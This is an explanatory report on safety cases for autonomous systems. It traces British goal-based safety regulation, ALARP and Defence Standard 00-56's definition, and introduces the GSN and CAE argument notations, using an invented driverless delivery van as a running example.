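# Safety cases for autonomous systems: structured arguments, evidence and Defence Standard 00-56

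## Why some dangerous systems must be argued safe before they are used

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that builds or runs the system makes the argument, and somebody else, usually a regulator, examines it before the system goes into service. In Britain, operators of nuclear power stations, chemical works, offshore oil platforms and railways have had to produce safety cases for decades, as have suppliers of military equipment. Defence Standard 00-56, which applies to those suppliers, contains the best-known definition of a safety case. Developers of driverless vehicles have since adopted the method.

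### Rules and goals

Much safety law is prescriptive, meaning that it lists precautions and inspectors check that people have taken them. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) contrasts this with goal-based regulation, using the example of a cliff. A prescriptive regulation requires a rail one metre high along the edge, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A goal-based regulation requires that people not fall over the edge, but leaves the means open. If the cliff's owner chooses a hedge or a warden, the owner has to show that this prevents falls, and a safety case is a demonstration of that kind.

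British factory law long contained both detailed rules and general requirements. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a regulator's account of the history, cites a 1965 rule that a power press could not be used after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 required secure fencing around every dangerous part of machinery, without specifying which parts were dangerous or what the fencing should be like.

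Prescriptive rules can work very well. The power press rules, backed by active inspectors, were widely credited with cutting accidents dramatically, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone researched the causes in detail. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) cites a British count of 561 steam boiler explosions and 636 deaths in the decade from 1866, compared with 317 explosions and 185 deaths in the decade from 1886, even though working pressures had risen considerably. Contemporaries credited better design, operation and technology, such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. Rules suit boilers because boilers are much alike and engineers had hundreds of explosions to learn from.

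A new technology has no record of past experience on which to base rules. Penny and colleagues point out that rules distilled from past experience may be irrelevant to an innovative design, or even create a danger. Rules also fix best practice as it stood when they were written, and can prevent a company from adopting something better. They also put responsibility in the wrong place, because a company that has carried out every listed action has done its legal duty, and people blame the regulator for any accident that follows, although the company knew the design best. A regulator who wanted to prescribe the safe design of a pedestrian detector would need to know more about detectors than the firms inventing them.

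But goal-based standards are expensive to meet. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) gives the example of the computer-based protection system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. Its software took around 50 person-years to assess, probably more than it took to develop, and the delay to the reactor's start cost many millions of dollars in lost income. Penny and colleagues add that some defence contractors still struggled to write a reasonable argument after several years under these standards, partly because safety staff often had to justify a design after others had finished it.

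Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the UK government, found that some smaller firms do too much or too little when given only a goal, and that an industry of compliance consultants tends to emerge to advise them. Some regulators still prefer rules where the hazard is obvious or public concern is high, and most real regimes mix the two approaches. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether there is any empirical basis for favouring either approach and reached no definitive conclusion. The preference for goals in new technology therefore rests mainly on the reasoning about novelty, and much less on measured results.

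### From reactors to the North Sea

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Rushby dates British safety cases for reactor designs to the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required every plant to have a licence, and an adequate safety case was one of the standard conditions. These early cases were narratives that described the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered switching to an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for its emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals.

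General workplace law moved in the same direction. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create risks be responsible for controlling them, that regulations set goals, and that precautions be proportionate to the risk, taking cost into account. Parliament based the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* on these ideas. The Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers have a similar duty to people outside the workforce whom the business may affect, such as neighbours and passers-by.

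In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. Two years later an accident at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. A European directive followed, and British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers to write a safety report covering their dangerous substances, the major accidents these might cause, and the measures against them. Wilkinson describes this as radical at the time because manufacturers now had to assess their own sites.

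The offshore oil industry stayed outside this development. Its safety regime had been a set of rigid regulations, applied to all installations alike and enforced by inspectors, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary presented its report to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen endorsed the Robens approach and recommended safety cases for every installation.

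The resulting regulations date from 1992, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reviewed their early effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The operator of each installation had to submit a safety case, a document showing that it had adequate systems for managing safety and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

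Within a decade, according to Rushby, reportable accidents in the industry had fallen by more than 75%. It is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to safety cases. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for HSE, and nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. A separate 1989 law had also required emergency valves on pipelines. Managers generally supported the idea of safety cases but complained about the paperwork, and one objected to writing separate cases for installations of identical design. HSE estimated the industry's compliance costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

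Operators' discoveries while writing safety cases provide more direct evidence. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform, later modified to take an extra pipeline, whose operator discovered excessive lengths of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves. The repair cost about £6 million. He thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, more than from the finished document.

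In 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield listed military systems and rail transport, along with nuclear and offshore work, as fields with explicit safety cases. Aviation had changed only in part. The UK aviation regulator drafted goal-based requirements for software in ground-based air traffic services, but developers of airborne software kept working through a long list of objectives in an industry guideline. The guideline's 2011 edition, DO-178C, has 71 objectives and mentions a structured argument as one way to justify an alternative method.

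### A delivery van with no driver

This report uses an invented example, a driverless van that delivers parcels in a town district of 25 square kilometres. It drives at up to 50 km/h, day and night, but not in snow. All the van's figures are illustrative.

The van is an autonomous system, meaning a machine that senses, decides and acts without a person supervising each action. If a cyclist swerves around a parked car, the van brakes without a human command. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits. The van's ADS includes the cameras and other sensors, the computers, and the software that controls steering and brakes. Cruise control is not an ADS because it leaves most of the driving task to a driver.

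The stated limits form the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times, in which the system is designed to operate. The van's ODD covers the streets of the district at any hour, at speeds up to 50 km/h and without snow. If snow begins to fall during a delivery, the van has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it can wait when it cannot continue safely. For instance, it could park in a side street, but stopping on a level crossing would not be acceptable.

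Some of the software, such as the van's pedestrian detector, is a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Engineers showed the detector many images with the people marked and adjusted it until its output matched the marks, without ever writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A hazard is a situation or event that could cause harm. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the example of water on a staircase, on which somebody could slip. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm and its severity, so a statement of risk is incomplete without both. It is a hazard when the van moves towards a pedestrian its detector has missed. The risk depends on how often this happens and ends in a collision, and on how badly the collision injures the pedestrian. At 10 km/h the hazard remains, but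 the risk is much smaller.

An operator can bring risk to zero only by stopping the activity. British law therefore requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in practice means the same as the wording of the 1974 Act. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could omit the precaution only by showing that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly justified.

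ALARP differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose an extra braking system for a fleet of vans costs £2 million and would prevent one death over the life of the fleet (both figures are illustrative). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives a benchmark value of about £1 million for preventing a fatality. An ordinary analysis would reject the brakes because they cost twice what they are worth. Under ALARP, the operator has to fit them unless it can show that a ratio of two to one is grossly disproportionate. HSE gives no fixed multiplier, but the greater the initial risk, the further costs may exceed benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate.

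Inspectors rarely need such calculations, because in most workplaces they can compare the precautions with recognised good practice. For a new technology there may be no relevant good practice, and HSE then expects the operator to follow whatever existing practice applies and work out the rest from first principles. The operator of a novel vehicle is likely to face this situation for many of its design choices.

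ALARP is part of a framework that sorts risks into three bands. The boundaries below are HSE's guideline figures for a person's annual risk of death.

| Band | Annual risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable ("unacceptable" in HSE's document) | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity stops or changes, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator reduces the risk until any further step would be grossly disproportionate |
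| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator does not usually ask for more, though the operator must still take reasonably practicable steps |

HSE warns against treating these figures as rigid. The van example supports this. If 50,000 people lived in the district (again an illustrative number) and each bore a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the vans would kill five residents annually, which no town would accept, yet the risk would still be at the edge of the tolerable band. At 1 in a million, the same population would suffer one death in twenty years. HSE observes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because public concern usually settles the matter well before a risk reaches them.

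HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors, but said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of the three bands. ALARP is only one possible acceptance criterion, or test of whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the developer of a driverless vehicle may choose another.

### Trained operators and bounded surroundings

Flixborough, Seveso and Piper Alpha were accidents in process industries, and Rushby notes that experience in those and similar industries largely shaped the idea of a safety case. Process plants have trained workers, and Wilkinson counts workforce involvement among the key features of every British safety case regime, since the people on the installation know what happens there in practice. Much of a plant's safety case describes their work, such as isolating equipment, testing for leaks and issuing permits for dangerous jobs.

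A plant also stays in one place. As the new regulations approached, one offshore operator moved its living quarters onto a separate structure, joined to the main complex by a 70-metre bridge. Engineers could calculate the length because they could predict how far the effects would reach if a riser, one of the platform's vertical pipes, failed. On land, the experts who advised HSE after Flixborough recommended planning controls to keep vulnerable populations away from hazardous sites, and instructions to the public on what to do in an emergency. Aircraft move, but the US government has licensed pilots, certified aircraft and established airways since 1926.

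The van has no trained operator on board who might notice that something is wrong. The people around it are untrained too, and include children on scooters and drunk people on their way home. Planners cannot keep the public at a distance because the van has to drive to their doors. Rushby argues that the difficulty of all safety assurance lies in the words "all circumstances it will encounter". Engineers can list much of what an oil platform will encounter. The organisation running the van can list every street in the district, but not everything that people will do there.

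## The definition in Defence Standard 00-56, phrase by phrase

Defence Standard 00-56 sets out the safety requirements for contractors that supply the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) with ships, aircraft, vehicles and software. The MOD's current edition, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires a safety case consisting of "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

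The standard binds a company only if a contract cites it, so a firm that delivers parcels in a town has no duties under it. The MOD can also alter or waive individual clauses. But the definition has spread well beyond defence, and UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, contains a nearly identical one.

### Eight issues since 1991

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) published an interim first issue of the standard on 5 April 1991 and replaced it with Issue 2 on 13 December 1996. Issue 3, also interim, followed on 17 December 2004. Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), dropped the interim label. Issue 5 appeared in 2014, Issue 6 in 2015 and Issue 7 in early 2017. The MOD published Issue 8, now numbered 00-056, on 14 October 2023. Its main change was to replace "should" with "shall" throughout the requirements, which turned recommendations into obligations.

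Safety engineers usually credit the definition to Issue 3. Issue 4 is consistent with that dating, since it contains the definition and its revision note describes only a clarification of Issue 3. Much of the wording is older. In 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield of the safety consultancy Adelard wrote about systems that are "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment".

Nothing appears to have replaced Issue 8. A standards catalogue lists it as the latest edition, and the MOD's safety policy of September 2026 still takes its definition of "system" from the standard. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025) is a draft international standard on system safety in complex defence programmes, but there is no indication that it will supersede Issue 8.

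### Five versions of one sentence

The MOD's wording varies, even within a single issue. The newest version is in its policy *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026).

| Text | What must be safe | Where | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 4, clause 9.1 | "a system" | "a given environment" | |
| Issue 4, glossary | "a system" | "a given operating environment" | No comma after "evidence" |
| Issue 8, clause 10.2.2 | "a system" | "a given environment" | No comma after "evidence" |
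| Issue 8, glossary | "a PSS" | "a given environment" | No comma after "evidence"; the case is "through-life" and covers people and procedures |
| JSP 815 Element 4 | "a system" | "a defined operating environment" | "valid justification" instead of "valid case" |

PSS stands for products, services and/or systems. The term lets the MOD apply one standard to a winch, a maintenance contract and an air traffic control centre. It fits the definition awkwardly, because a product on its own has no particular use or surroundings in which to be safe. The MOD in effect concedes this in its guidance in Part 2 of the standard (2023). The supplier of an off-the-shelf winch may only need to provide a summary of its hazards, failure modes and load limits, and the safety case then covers the lifeboat system that uses the winch.

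"Through-life" means the case covers everything from the first concept to disposal. For the delivery van, that would include testing, charging, repairs and battery disposal, as well as driving.

Both issues define "operating environment" but neither defines "environment". An operating environment is the total set of external conditions, natural and induced, that a system is exposed to at any moment. If the two terms mean the same, as the ministry's interchangeable use of them suggests, then a safety case has to cover a great many conditions. The van's operating environment includes rain, darkness, a neighbour's floodlight and a football rolling into the road.

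The missing comma is probably a slip. Clause 9.1 of Issue 4 includes it, so there the argument provides the case and the evidence supports the argument. Without the comma, a strict reader would conclude that the evidence provides the case.

### Two other definitions

Adelard's definition puts the evidence first. For Bishop and Bloomfield, a safety case is a "documented body of evidence", and the argument it supplies for adequate safety has to be valid and convince the reader. Both definitions require evidence and argument, but a contractor who thinks of the case as a body of evidence may be more tempted to collect documents and leave the reasoning until last. Adelard's "adequately" makes explicit that safety is a matter of degree, which the MOD leaves to its definition of "safe". Adelard's wording has no counterpart to the MOD's "comprehensible".

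The 1997 issue of Defence Standard 00-55, the companion standard for software, required a narrower kind of safety case. It had to give a reasoned justification, based on objective evidence, that the software satisfies or will satisfy the safety aspects of its requirements. Meeting requirements is easier to check than safety, because engineers can compare the software with a written specification. But software can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous. If the specification for the van's pedestrian detector covered only people taller than one metre, a detector that missed every toddler could pass. The same detector would fail under the 00-56 definition, because the conclusion has to be about the safety of the whole system in use.

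### Argument and evidence

An argument has structure when a reader can see which claim each piece of evidence supports and how the smaller claims together support the main one. The claim that the van stops for pedestrians depends on the detector finding the pedestrian, the software applying the brakes in time, and the brakes stopping the van in the remaining distance. Each of these needs its own evidence. Under Issue 4, the argument must also show that the evidence is sufficient. A folder of 300 successful test reports would not meet this requirement if nobody had explained what the tests together show. The standard lets the contractor choose the layout, and many engineers draw the argument as a diagram.

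Issue 8 requires the body of evidence to be objective where practicable, so the contractor cannot rely on a designer's statement of confidence when a test is possible. The contractor must also include evidence from subcontractors, so the van's developer could not rely only on assurances from the firm that makes its laser sensors. Tests are usually preferable, but some requirements can be shown to be met only by analysis, for example when a part should fail so rarely that no affordable test would show a failure.

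The evidence also has to be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. If all the evidence about pedestrians came from a test track where the dummy reflected radar more strongly than a human body, every result would be too favourable, and more runs with the same dummy would not reveal the error. Recordings of real pedestrians in the district would provide a partly independent check.

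Clause 10.2 adds duties that the definition does not mention. The contractor must show compliance with the relevant law and standards, and must justify its choice of analysis methods. The case must also identify how to deal with any remaining shortfall against the safety requirements, so a contractor can admit a gap. If the van's developer has no evidence about heavy hail, for example, it can say so in the case and specify that the vans stay in the depot when hail is forecast. The safety case report must then explain why it is still reasonable to operate the system and how the operator will limit the remaining risk.

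### Compelling and comprehensible

A compelling case would persuade an informed reader who started out doubtful. Under Issue 4, the quantity and quality of evidence required depend on the risk the system would pose without any precautions, how complex it is, and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. A driverless van weighs over a tonne, runs on a great deal of software and has few predecessors, so its case needs more evidence than an ordinary van's. In its 2026 policy, the Ministry of Defence uses similar considerations to decide whether a system needs a safety case at all. Simple, routine activities need only a risk assessment.

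The definition includes the word "valid" partly because a safety case can persuade people and still be wrong. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft satisfied the people responsible for it before one of the aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people.

Whether a safety case is "comprehensible" depends on who has to understand it. The Ministry of Defence's policy on equipment, *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), requires that the operators understand the case and that the workforce have ready access to it. The van's case would fail if the depot manager, deciding whether to send the vans out in fog, could not find what it contains about fog. Issue 8 recommends a single safety case where possible, because dividing the material adds complexity, but also notes that one case can grow too large to follow.

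### What "valid" means here

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. A valid argument can have false premises, as in "Every vehicle with a camera is safe; the van has a camera; therefore the van is safe." Logicians call a valid argument with true premises sound.

Hardly any complete safety argument is valid in this sense. Even if the van brakes for the dummy in all of 2,000 track tests, it could still hit somebody tomorrow. The tests make the conclusion more probable but don't guarantee it.

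The MOD does not define "valid", but elsewhere it uses the word more loosely than logicians do. Under Issue 8, contractors must review and update the safety case after changes so that it remains valid. New software may make one of an argument's premises false, but it cannot make a logically valid argument invalid. Under the equipment policy, the MOD similarly checks that a case's assumptions are "still valid" when parts age or the people using the equipment change. In this usage, a valid case seems to be one whose evidence is true of the current system and whose steps a competent reader would accept. This is closer to what logicians call "sound", but it does not require certainty.

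The van's case would therefore stop being valid if it relied on braking tests with one type of tyre and the depot later fitted another. This is true even if the tests were done correctly, because they did not cover the van with its new tyres.

This looseness is unavoidable, because no system could meet a demand for logical certainty. But the standard contains no rule for deciding when an uncertain step is good enough, so two assessors can disagree about the same step and both cite the definition. Issue 8 also requires arguments and evidence to be "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy", but does not define those words.

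### Safe

Issue 4 defined a system as "safe" only if somebody had demonstrated that its risk was ALARP and either tolerable or broadly acceptable, and if it met the relevant prescriptive requirements. A harmless van with no paperwork was therefore not safe under that definition. Issue 8 defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", which describes the system's effects, whether or not anybody has demonstrated them.

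ALARP is no longer in the definition of "safe", but it remains in the standard. The introduction commits the MOD to reducing all identified risks to life until they are ALARP and tolerable. Only an "accountable person", somebody with the authority to make executive decisions about safety, may judge that this has happened, and the contractor's safety case supports that judgment. Evidence that the developer's driverless vans injure fewer people than vans with drivers would not show that the risks are ALARP if a cheap extra sensor could prevent further injuries and the developer had never considered it.

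The two issues also differ on what counts as harm. Issue 4 included material loss, so it counted as harm if the van demolished a garden wall. Issue 8 covers death, injury (including psychological injury) and damage to health, so the wall matters only if its collapse could hurt somebody. Issue 8 is not quite consistent, because its glossary still lists damage to property in the definition of a hazard.

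### A given application and a given environment

"Application" means what people use the system for. It belongs in the definition because the risks depend on the use. A ship's crew might use the same model of winch to transfer supplies at sea or to lower a lifeboat. The winch can trap hands in either use, but the people nearby, the urgency and the consequences of a jam differ. Under the Ministry of Defence guidance, engineers therefore apply ALARP to the whole system in its particular use, and may fit a guard around the winch as a result.

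The van's application is parcel delivery. If the operator started carrying passengers, the existing case would not cover them, because nobody had examined what hard braking does to a person standing in the back. Carrying gas cylinders would also be a new application, even on the same streets. The Ministry of Defence advises staff to update the risk assessment when they plan to use military equipment outside the parameters of its approved case.

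The van's given environment corresponds to its operational design domain. Evidence gathered only on dry summer days would not support this case, since the domain includes wet November nights. The 2026 policy's phrase, "defined operating environment", makes clearer that somebody has to write the limits down.

### The case and the documents around it

The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the safety case from several documents that feed or summarise it, although people often call a thick report "the safety case". The last two entries in this table are general engineering documents, included because people also confuse them with a safety case.

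| Item | What it contains | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Information set | All safety-related information from design and analysis | Every design file, test log and hazard study |
| Safety case | The argument, with the evidence it draws from the information set | The whole argument that the van is safe in its district |
| Safety case report | A summary of the case at one moment | A document for the person who decides whether to begin deliveries |
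| Command summary | Essential safety information for whoever manages the system in use | Two pages that tell the depot manager when to keep the vans in |
| Hazard log | A continually updated record of hazards, possible accidents and their status | The entry for a van moving towards an undetected pedestrian |
| Test report | The results of particular tests | Stopping distances on a wet track |
| Certificate | Somebody's decision that an item met certain criteria | An approval of the braking system |

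A report can go out of date as the safety case changes, and even a perfect hazard log contains no argument that the risks are acceptable together. A certificate is at most evidence for a safety case, and its value depends on what the certifier examined.

The distinction also matters commercially because, according to the notes in Issue 8, the contractor may not have to deliver the safety case itself, and the MOD may receive only the reports and summaries. If the MOD may later want another company to support the equipment, the contract needs to provide for delivery of the full case. The report must at least let a reader trace from the summary to the complete case.

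The MOD's own terminology is not entirely consistent. Its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for project staff, describes the case as bringing together all of a project's safety information, whereas in Issue 8 the case is only a subset of that information. The 2026 policy allows parts of the armed forces to use other names for a safety case, such as "safety management plan", but in the standard that is a separate document about who will do what. In military aviation, only the case for the complete air system is called a safety case, and the supporting ones are called "safety assessments".

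### The duty to look for counter-evidence

Counter-evidence is evidence that could refute a safety claim, such as a recording of the van failing to slow down for a pedestrian. Issue 8 requires contractors to carry out engineering activities "capable of detecting counter-evidence". Suppose engineers test the pedestrian detector with an adult dummy in a bright coat at noon. A thousand successes would be little evidence that it can detect a child in dark clothes at dusk, because the test could not have exposed a weakness there. To meet the requirement, the engineers would have to include the conditions in which they most expect the detector to fail.

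Counter-evidence can come from incidents, accidents, engineering work or a change in the operating environment. A misread requirement, for example, costs least to correct when it is found in a design review. If an accident reveals the mistake, it may also indicate that the contractor's engineering and safety processes were inadequate, since they should have caught it.

The mandatory part of Issue 4 did not use the term "counter-evidence", but it required contractors to investigate in-service data that might refute the safety case, and to act if the data did refute it. Issue 8 extends the idea to the design stage and to the safety case report. A reader should in principle be able to trace any counter-evidence the contractor has identified from the report, so a report that gave no way to find a failed test would not comply.

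The standard sets no minimum for how hard contractors must search for counter-evidence, and the contractor who picks the methods usually wants the system to pass. Contractors must identify the most effective methods for showing that the system meets its requirements "or providing counter-evidence", and a reluctant firm could read the "or" as permission to look only for supporting evidence. The main check is that the contractor must list the methods in its safety management plan, which the MOD must agree to.

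### Learned software and unexpected behaviour

Issue 8 requires contractors to trace each safety requirement back to its source and to record evidence that the system meets it. With conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "brake if a person is within stopping distance" to the lines of code that implement it. The van's pedestrian detector instead relies on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can identify which ones enable it to recognise a person with a pram.

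The note to clause 9.3 states that it may be impossible to track requirements directly into a system that uses machine learning. In that case, the contractor must preserve the intent of the requirement and document its approach in the safety management plan. The note to clause 9.4 requires the contractor to provide "alternative arguments" about how the system implements the requirement, so that the hazard log remains valid.

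The notes do not explain what an adequate alternative argument would contain. For the van, it might combine the detector's results on thousands of marked images from the district with a separate radar that triggers the brakes for any large object ahead. The contractor and the ministry would have to decide whether that is enough, although Defence Standard 00-055 covers learned software in more detail.

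Machine learning also makes record-keeping harder. The information set must be good enough for others to review and repeat the safety-relevant design work and analysis. For a learned component, that could mean keeping the exact images used to train each version, and the MOD advises contractors to plan early for such large and fast-changing data sets. Another note recommends automated logging and analysis because it may not be obvious that an incident has happened when a system operates remotely. For example, a van with nobody on board could clip a cyclist's handlebar and drive on.

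According to a note to clause 9.10, autonomous systems may by their nature behave in unexpected ways. When they do, somebody must analyse whether the behaviour is "part of the design or counter-evidence". For example, the van might stop for eight seconds at an empty junction. If the logs show that its laser sensor had picked up a child behind a hedge, the stop supports the safety case. But the detector might have mistaken a poster for a person. The stop would then count against any claim that the van does not brake without cause, and a driver following closely could run into the back of it.

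The note's two categories overlap more than its wording suggests. A rule that stops the van whenever it is uncertain is part of the design but may still be dangerous on a level crossing. The analysis is therefore not complete once it shows that the van did what its designers intended. The useful part of the note is its requirement to investigate surprises even when nobody was hurt.

### When the system changes

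Clause 11 of Issue 8, which deals with change, requires the contractor to record the exact configuration, or "build state", of every item it delivers. If 12 vans in a fleet of 40 have a new type of camera, the operator has at least two build states on the road, and the evidence from one may not hold for the other.

For every change, planned or unplanned, the contractor must be able to identify and assess the effect on safety. It then updates the hazard analysis as necessary and reviews the safety case and its report. If a change makes the system less safe, the contractor must propose and carry out further revisions to restore safety. Plans for installing an update should allow a return to the previous configuration so far as is reasonably practicable. For example, if a new version of the van's software brakes late in rain, it should be possible to restore the previous version overnight.

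In its equipment policy, the Ministry of Defence recommends, but does not require, updating the safety case after any "material change" to the understanding, risk profile, design or operation of the equipment, and reviewing it at least every two years. Two years may be a short interval for a ship, but a van that receives new software every fortnight would go through about 52 versions in that time. Keeping the van's safety case current between reviews would therefore depend almost entirely on somebody recognising when a change is material.

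In principle, the contractor should immediately amend the case, the report and the command summary for a build state. In practice, according to the same note in Issue 8, somebody has to weigh the cost of new documents against the declining accuracy of the argument, which may lead to a wrong estimate of the risk. The glossary describes a safety case as "through-life", but the contractor has to maintain it only for the life of the contract. If the van's developer stopped supporting the van after five years and the operator kept it running for ten, somebody else would have to obtain a copy of the case and take over maintaining it.

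## How a safety argument is structured

Defence Standard 00-56 requires a structured argument but leaves the structure to the contractor. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, writes that the safety cases he reviewed often contained hundreds of pages of analysis tables but hardly any explanation of how these related to the safety objectives. Readers had to guess at the argument. Kelly also points out that a company with a document called the Safety Case does not necessarily have a safety case.

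He calls argument without evidence "unfounded" and evidence without argument "unexplained". Suppose the delivery van's developer writes that the van stops for pedestrians because its detector finds them and its brakes are good. The reasoning is clear, but nobody has shown that either premise is true. If the developer instead supplies only a folder of successful test reports, a reader cannot tell whether stops for a dummy are meant to show that the brakes work, that the detector works or that the van is safe near a school. Each of those conclusions would need different tests.

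Most safety cases set out their arguments in prose. Kelly accepts that this can work, but he also quotes a real industrial safety case in which two sentences refer to a set of assumptions in one document and a numbered hazard in another before making their point. Not every engineer writes clearly, and colleagues can interpret the same paragraph differently without noticing. Engineers therefore looked for ways to draw the argument as a diagram.

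### Toulmin's parts of an argument

Both main diagram methods draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s divided practical arguments into parts. The claim is the statement being argued for, for example that the van can stop within 25 metres from 50 km/h in rain. The grounds are the particular facts that support it, such as 200 stops on a wet test track, all within that distance. The warrant is the general rule that connects the facts to the claim, in this case that the van needs about the same distance to stop on the district's streets as on the track. If somebody questions the warrant, the developer needs backing for it, such as friction measurements on both surfaces. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant fails, such as spilt diesel on the road. A folder of test reports contains only grounds, so it leaves out the warrant, which is often the weakest part of an argument.

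According to Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra's *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, the consultancy Adelard based its method on Toulmin's scheme and on experience with real safety cases, including early assessment work in the 1980s on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Researchers at York developed the other method, Goal Structuring Notation, in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, acknowledges that Toulmin heavily influenced the notation's early development.

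The two methods largely left out Toulmin's rebuttals. Bishop and colleagues match the other parts of Toulmin's model to elements of both methods but give no counterpart for rebuttal. The 2021 edition of the York notation added symbols for challenging a claim, which let authors record defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt.

Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. In logic, people can check the reasoning separately from the subject matter. Anyone who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, must accept B, whatever the letters stand for. Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up that separation. Rushby's objection is a good one for any step that engineers could turn into strict logic. It has less force for the wet track, because no rule of logic can settle whether a test surface resembles a street.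 Somebody who knows about tyres has to judge that, and Rushby accepts that safety arguments need such steps.

### Goal Structuring Notation

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the author draws each part of the argument as a box whose shape indicates its type.

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, worded as a full sentence | "The brakes stop the van within 25 metres" |
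| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller goals support a larger one | Argument over each hazard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The wet-track test report |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the meaning or limits of a goal or strategy | The operational design domain |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author intentionally leaves unsupported | "Every van has the tested type of tyre" |
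| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author chose a goal or strategy | Why arguing hazard by hazard suits the van |
| Away goal | Rectangle with a lower compartment that names a module | A copy of a goal that another module supports | The brake supplier's claim about stopping distance |
| Module | Rectangle with a tab, like a folder | A separate part of the argument | The brake supplier's whole argument |

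Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect the goal to its context, assumptions and justifications. One piece of the argument may support several goals, but the arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A context or assumption applies to everything below the box it is attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that box.

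Kelly, the main developer of GSN, lists early users of the notation, including the projects for the Eurofighter's avionics, the Jubilee Line extension in London and Rolls-Royce's Trent engine controls. He reports that companies had better discussions and agreed on their arguments sooner, but this is his testimony rather than a measured result. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

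### Claims-Argument-Evidence

Adelard's notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), has only the three elements in its name. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is the basis for the claim and may be a fact, an assumption or a smaller claim. The argument explains how the evidence is linked to the claim, and so combines Toulmin's warrant and backing.

Bishop and colleagues distinguish three types of argument, listed here in the order they prefer, other things being equal. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as in a mathematical proof about software. A probabilistic argument establishes a number, such as a failure rate. A qualitative argument relies on something only indirectly connected with the property in question, such as staff experience or compliance with a standard.

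Adelard also offers a set of building blocks for single steps. Rushby describes five:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by component, environment or phase of operation.
- Substitution carries a claim over from an equivalent system.
- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one.
- Calculation derives a claim from others.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to its evidence.

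Each block has conditions for its proper use. For example, the van's developer can use the substitution block to carry a claim about braking from last month's software to this month's only if there is reason to believe that the two versions are equivalent in how they brake.

### What each notation hides

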